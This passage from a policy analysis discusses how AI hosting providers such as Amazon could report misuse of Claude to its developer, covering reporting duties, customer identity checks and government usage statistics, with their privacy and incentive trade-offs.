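A patient who complains about a pump wants the manufacturer to know about the problem and has agreed to have it looked into. Prompts are private communications written to get an answer, and a lawyer who asks Claude about a client's case has not agreed to have anyone look into it. If hosts had to copy prompts to developers because distributors copy complaints to manufacturers, they would be passing on confidential material from millions of people who were not reporting a problem.

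The people responsible for misuse also won't complain. A nurse and a patient both want a safe pump, but someone who uses a model to write malware is satisfied when the malware works. The victim may not know that the attacker used AI, or which model. Nothing on a stolen database identifies Claude the way the code on a pump identifies the product.

A medical device distributor doesn't normally operate the device, and it waits for complaints because it can't see what happens in the hospital. Amazon runs Claude on its own servers and can examine the traffic, so a law modelled on the rules for device distributors would require less of a host than it can do. Amazon also makes competing models, so it might object to handing over "any information" that Anthropic asked for.

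The comparison works best for real complaints. Suppose a retailer's security team finds that an attacker used a Bedrock account, and writes to Amazon about it. With the retailer's permission, Amazon could forward the letter to Anthropic without reading any customer's prompts. A law could require this now with little loss of privacy. Such a law would help only with attacks that victims had traced, but the developer's help would be most valuable in those cases.

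### A duty on hosts to report

Legislators could go further and require a host to report serious misuse that the host itself has confirmed. The report might have to reach the developer within 72 hours and state the model, the type of harm, the dates and a coded account number. In the Vienna example, Amazon would have had to tell Anthropic about the hidden instruction by 6 March. Because the duty would bind every host, none would lose customers by reporting.

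One objection is that a duty to report findings gives hosts a reason to find less. A host could raise its classifier's threshold or dismiss its reviewers, and then truthfully say that it had confirmed nothing. Legislators could also set a minimum standard for screening, but they would then have to decide how much surveillance of private prompts to require, and small hosts might not be able to afford the screening.

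Hosts could also report too much. If a company can be fined for missing a case but not for a false alarm, it will report anything doubtful. US banks have a similar incentive and filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. A developer that received thousands of weak alerts a day might overlook an important one, and innocent customers would have a record of suspicion that they couldn't see.

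It is also unclear what the duty should require for open-weight models. An American host that caught someone misusing Kimi would have to warn its developer, Moonshot, in China, which can't close the user's account with the host. Moonshot could use the report to make its next model harder to misuse, but the host's customers, and probably its government, would want the report to contain very little.

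The host could report to a government agency instead. This would avoid giving information to a competitor, and an agency that received reports from several hosts could connect attacks that each had seen only in part. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the police if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act covers services that store users' information, so it is debatable whether it covers a company that runs a model and discards the prompts.

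The main objection to reporting to governments is that it would reveal to the state what people ask AI in private. In the United States, a federal law requiring hosts to search prompts for evidence of crime might also make prosecutions harder, because judges could treat the searches as the government's own and exclude evidence obtained without a warrant. This is one reason US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material but not to look for it.

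An agency might also keep what it learns to itself, so the law would have to require it to warn the developer unless this would endanger an investigation. The AI Act doesn't require this. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep records, and can inspect them, but it may use the information only for the purposes of the Act.

### Rules for identifying customers

A host can keep out banned customers if it knows who its customers are. In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out very large amounts of computing power should verify their customers, as banks do, and report high-risk ones to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.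 The department had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later.

Both proposals mainly concerned people who train models. Identity checks on people who use models would make it harder for a banned group to return under a new name. If every host used the same reliable identifier, investigators could also link accounts at different companies. They can rarely do this with today's session numbers and hashed emails.

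Identity checks don't show what a customer does. They also don't help with stolen keys, because the verified customer is the victim. A criminal can get around them by setting up a shell company or paying someone with a clean record to open an account. And when an application builder sends thousands of users' requests through one account, the host would verify only the builder unless the rule also required checks on the builder's users.

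Identity checks also exclude some honest people, such as students without passports or dissidents who fear the government. Requiring identification only from customers who spend heavily or use the most capable models would help. Attackers could stay under the spending threshold by splitting their work across accounts, though this would make their work slower and more expensive.

The developer would receive none of this information unless the law also let the host share it. A useful version of the law might let Anthropic ask Amazon whether a person Anthropic had banned also had a Bedrock account. Amazon could answer yes or no without sharing its customer list.

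### Statistics that governments could collect

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect information on how people use AI, beginning with voluntary requests. Their model is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. They warn that the companies that volunteer the most information may not be typical. Governments could therefore pass a law like the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. The table gives some of the figures they suggest, with the drawbacks they acknowledge.

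| Figure | Usual source | What it would help with | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of use by industry | Hosts | Finding critical sectors that depend too heavily on one model | Could reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Application builders | Deciding which uses to regulate first | Also commercially sensitive |
| Chat logs, with users' consent | Application builders | Studying problems such as flattery and failed safeguards | Privacy, and users who agree may behave differently |
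| Refused requests and closed accounts | Not specified | Measuring misuse and how well safeguards work | Gives companies a reason to detect less, and may inform attackers |

The last row would be the most useful to a developer. If Amazon had to report every quarter how many Claude requests it screened, flagged and refused, and how many accounts it closed, Anthropic could compare those figures with its own. Suppose Anthropic closed 40 accounts per million on its own platform and Amazon closed two per million. Anthropic would then have a reason to ask Amazon about the difference, which might arise because Amazon's customers misuse Claude less or because Amazon's classifiers miss some misuse.

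For that to happen, the government would have to publish the figures or send them to the developer. Stein and colleagues note that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety. But publishing exact figures for each host would show attackers where they were least likely to be caught. A government could publish industry totals and give each developer the figures for its own models, on condition that only the developer's safety team used them.
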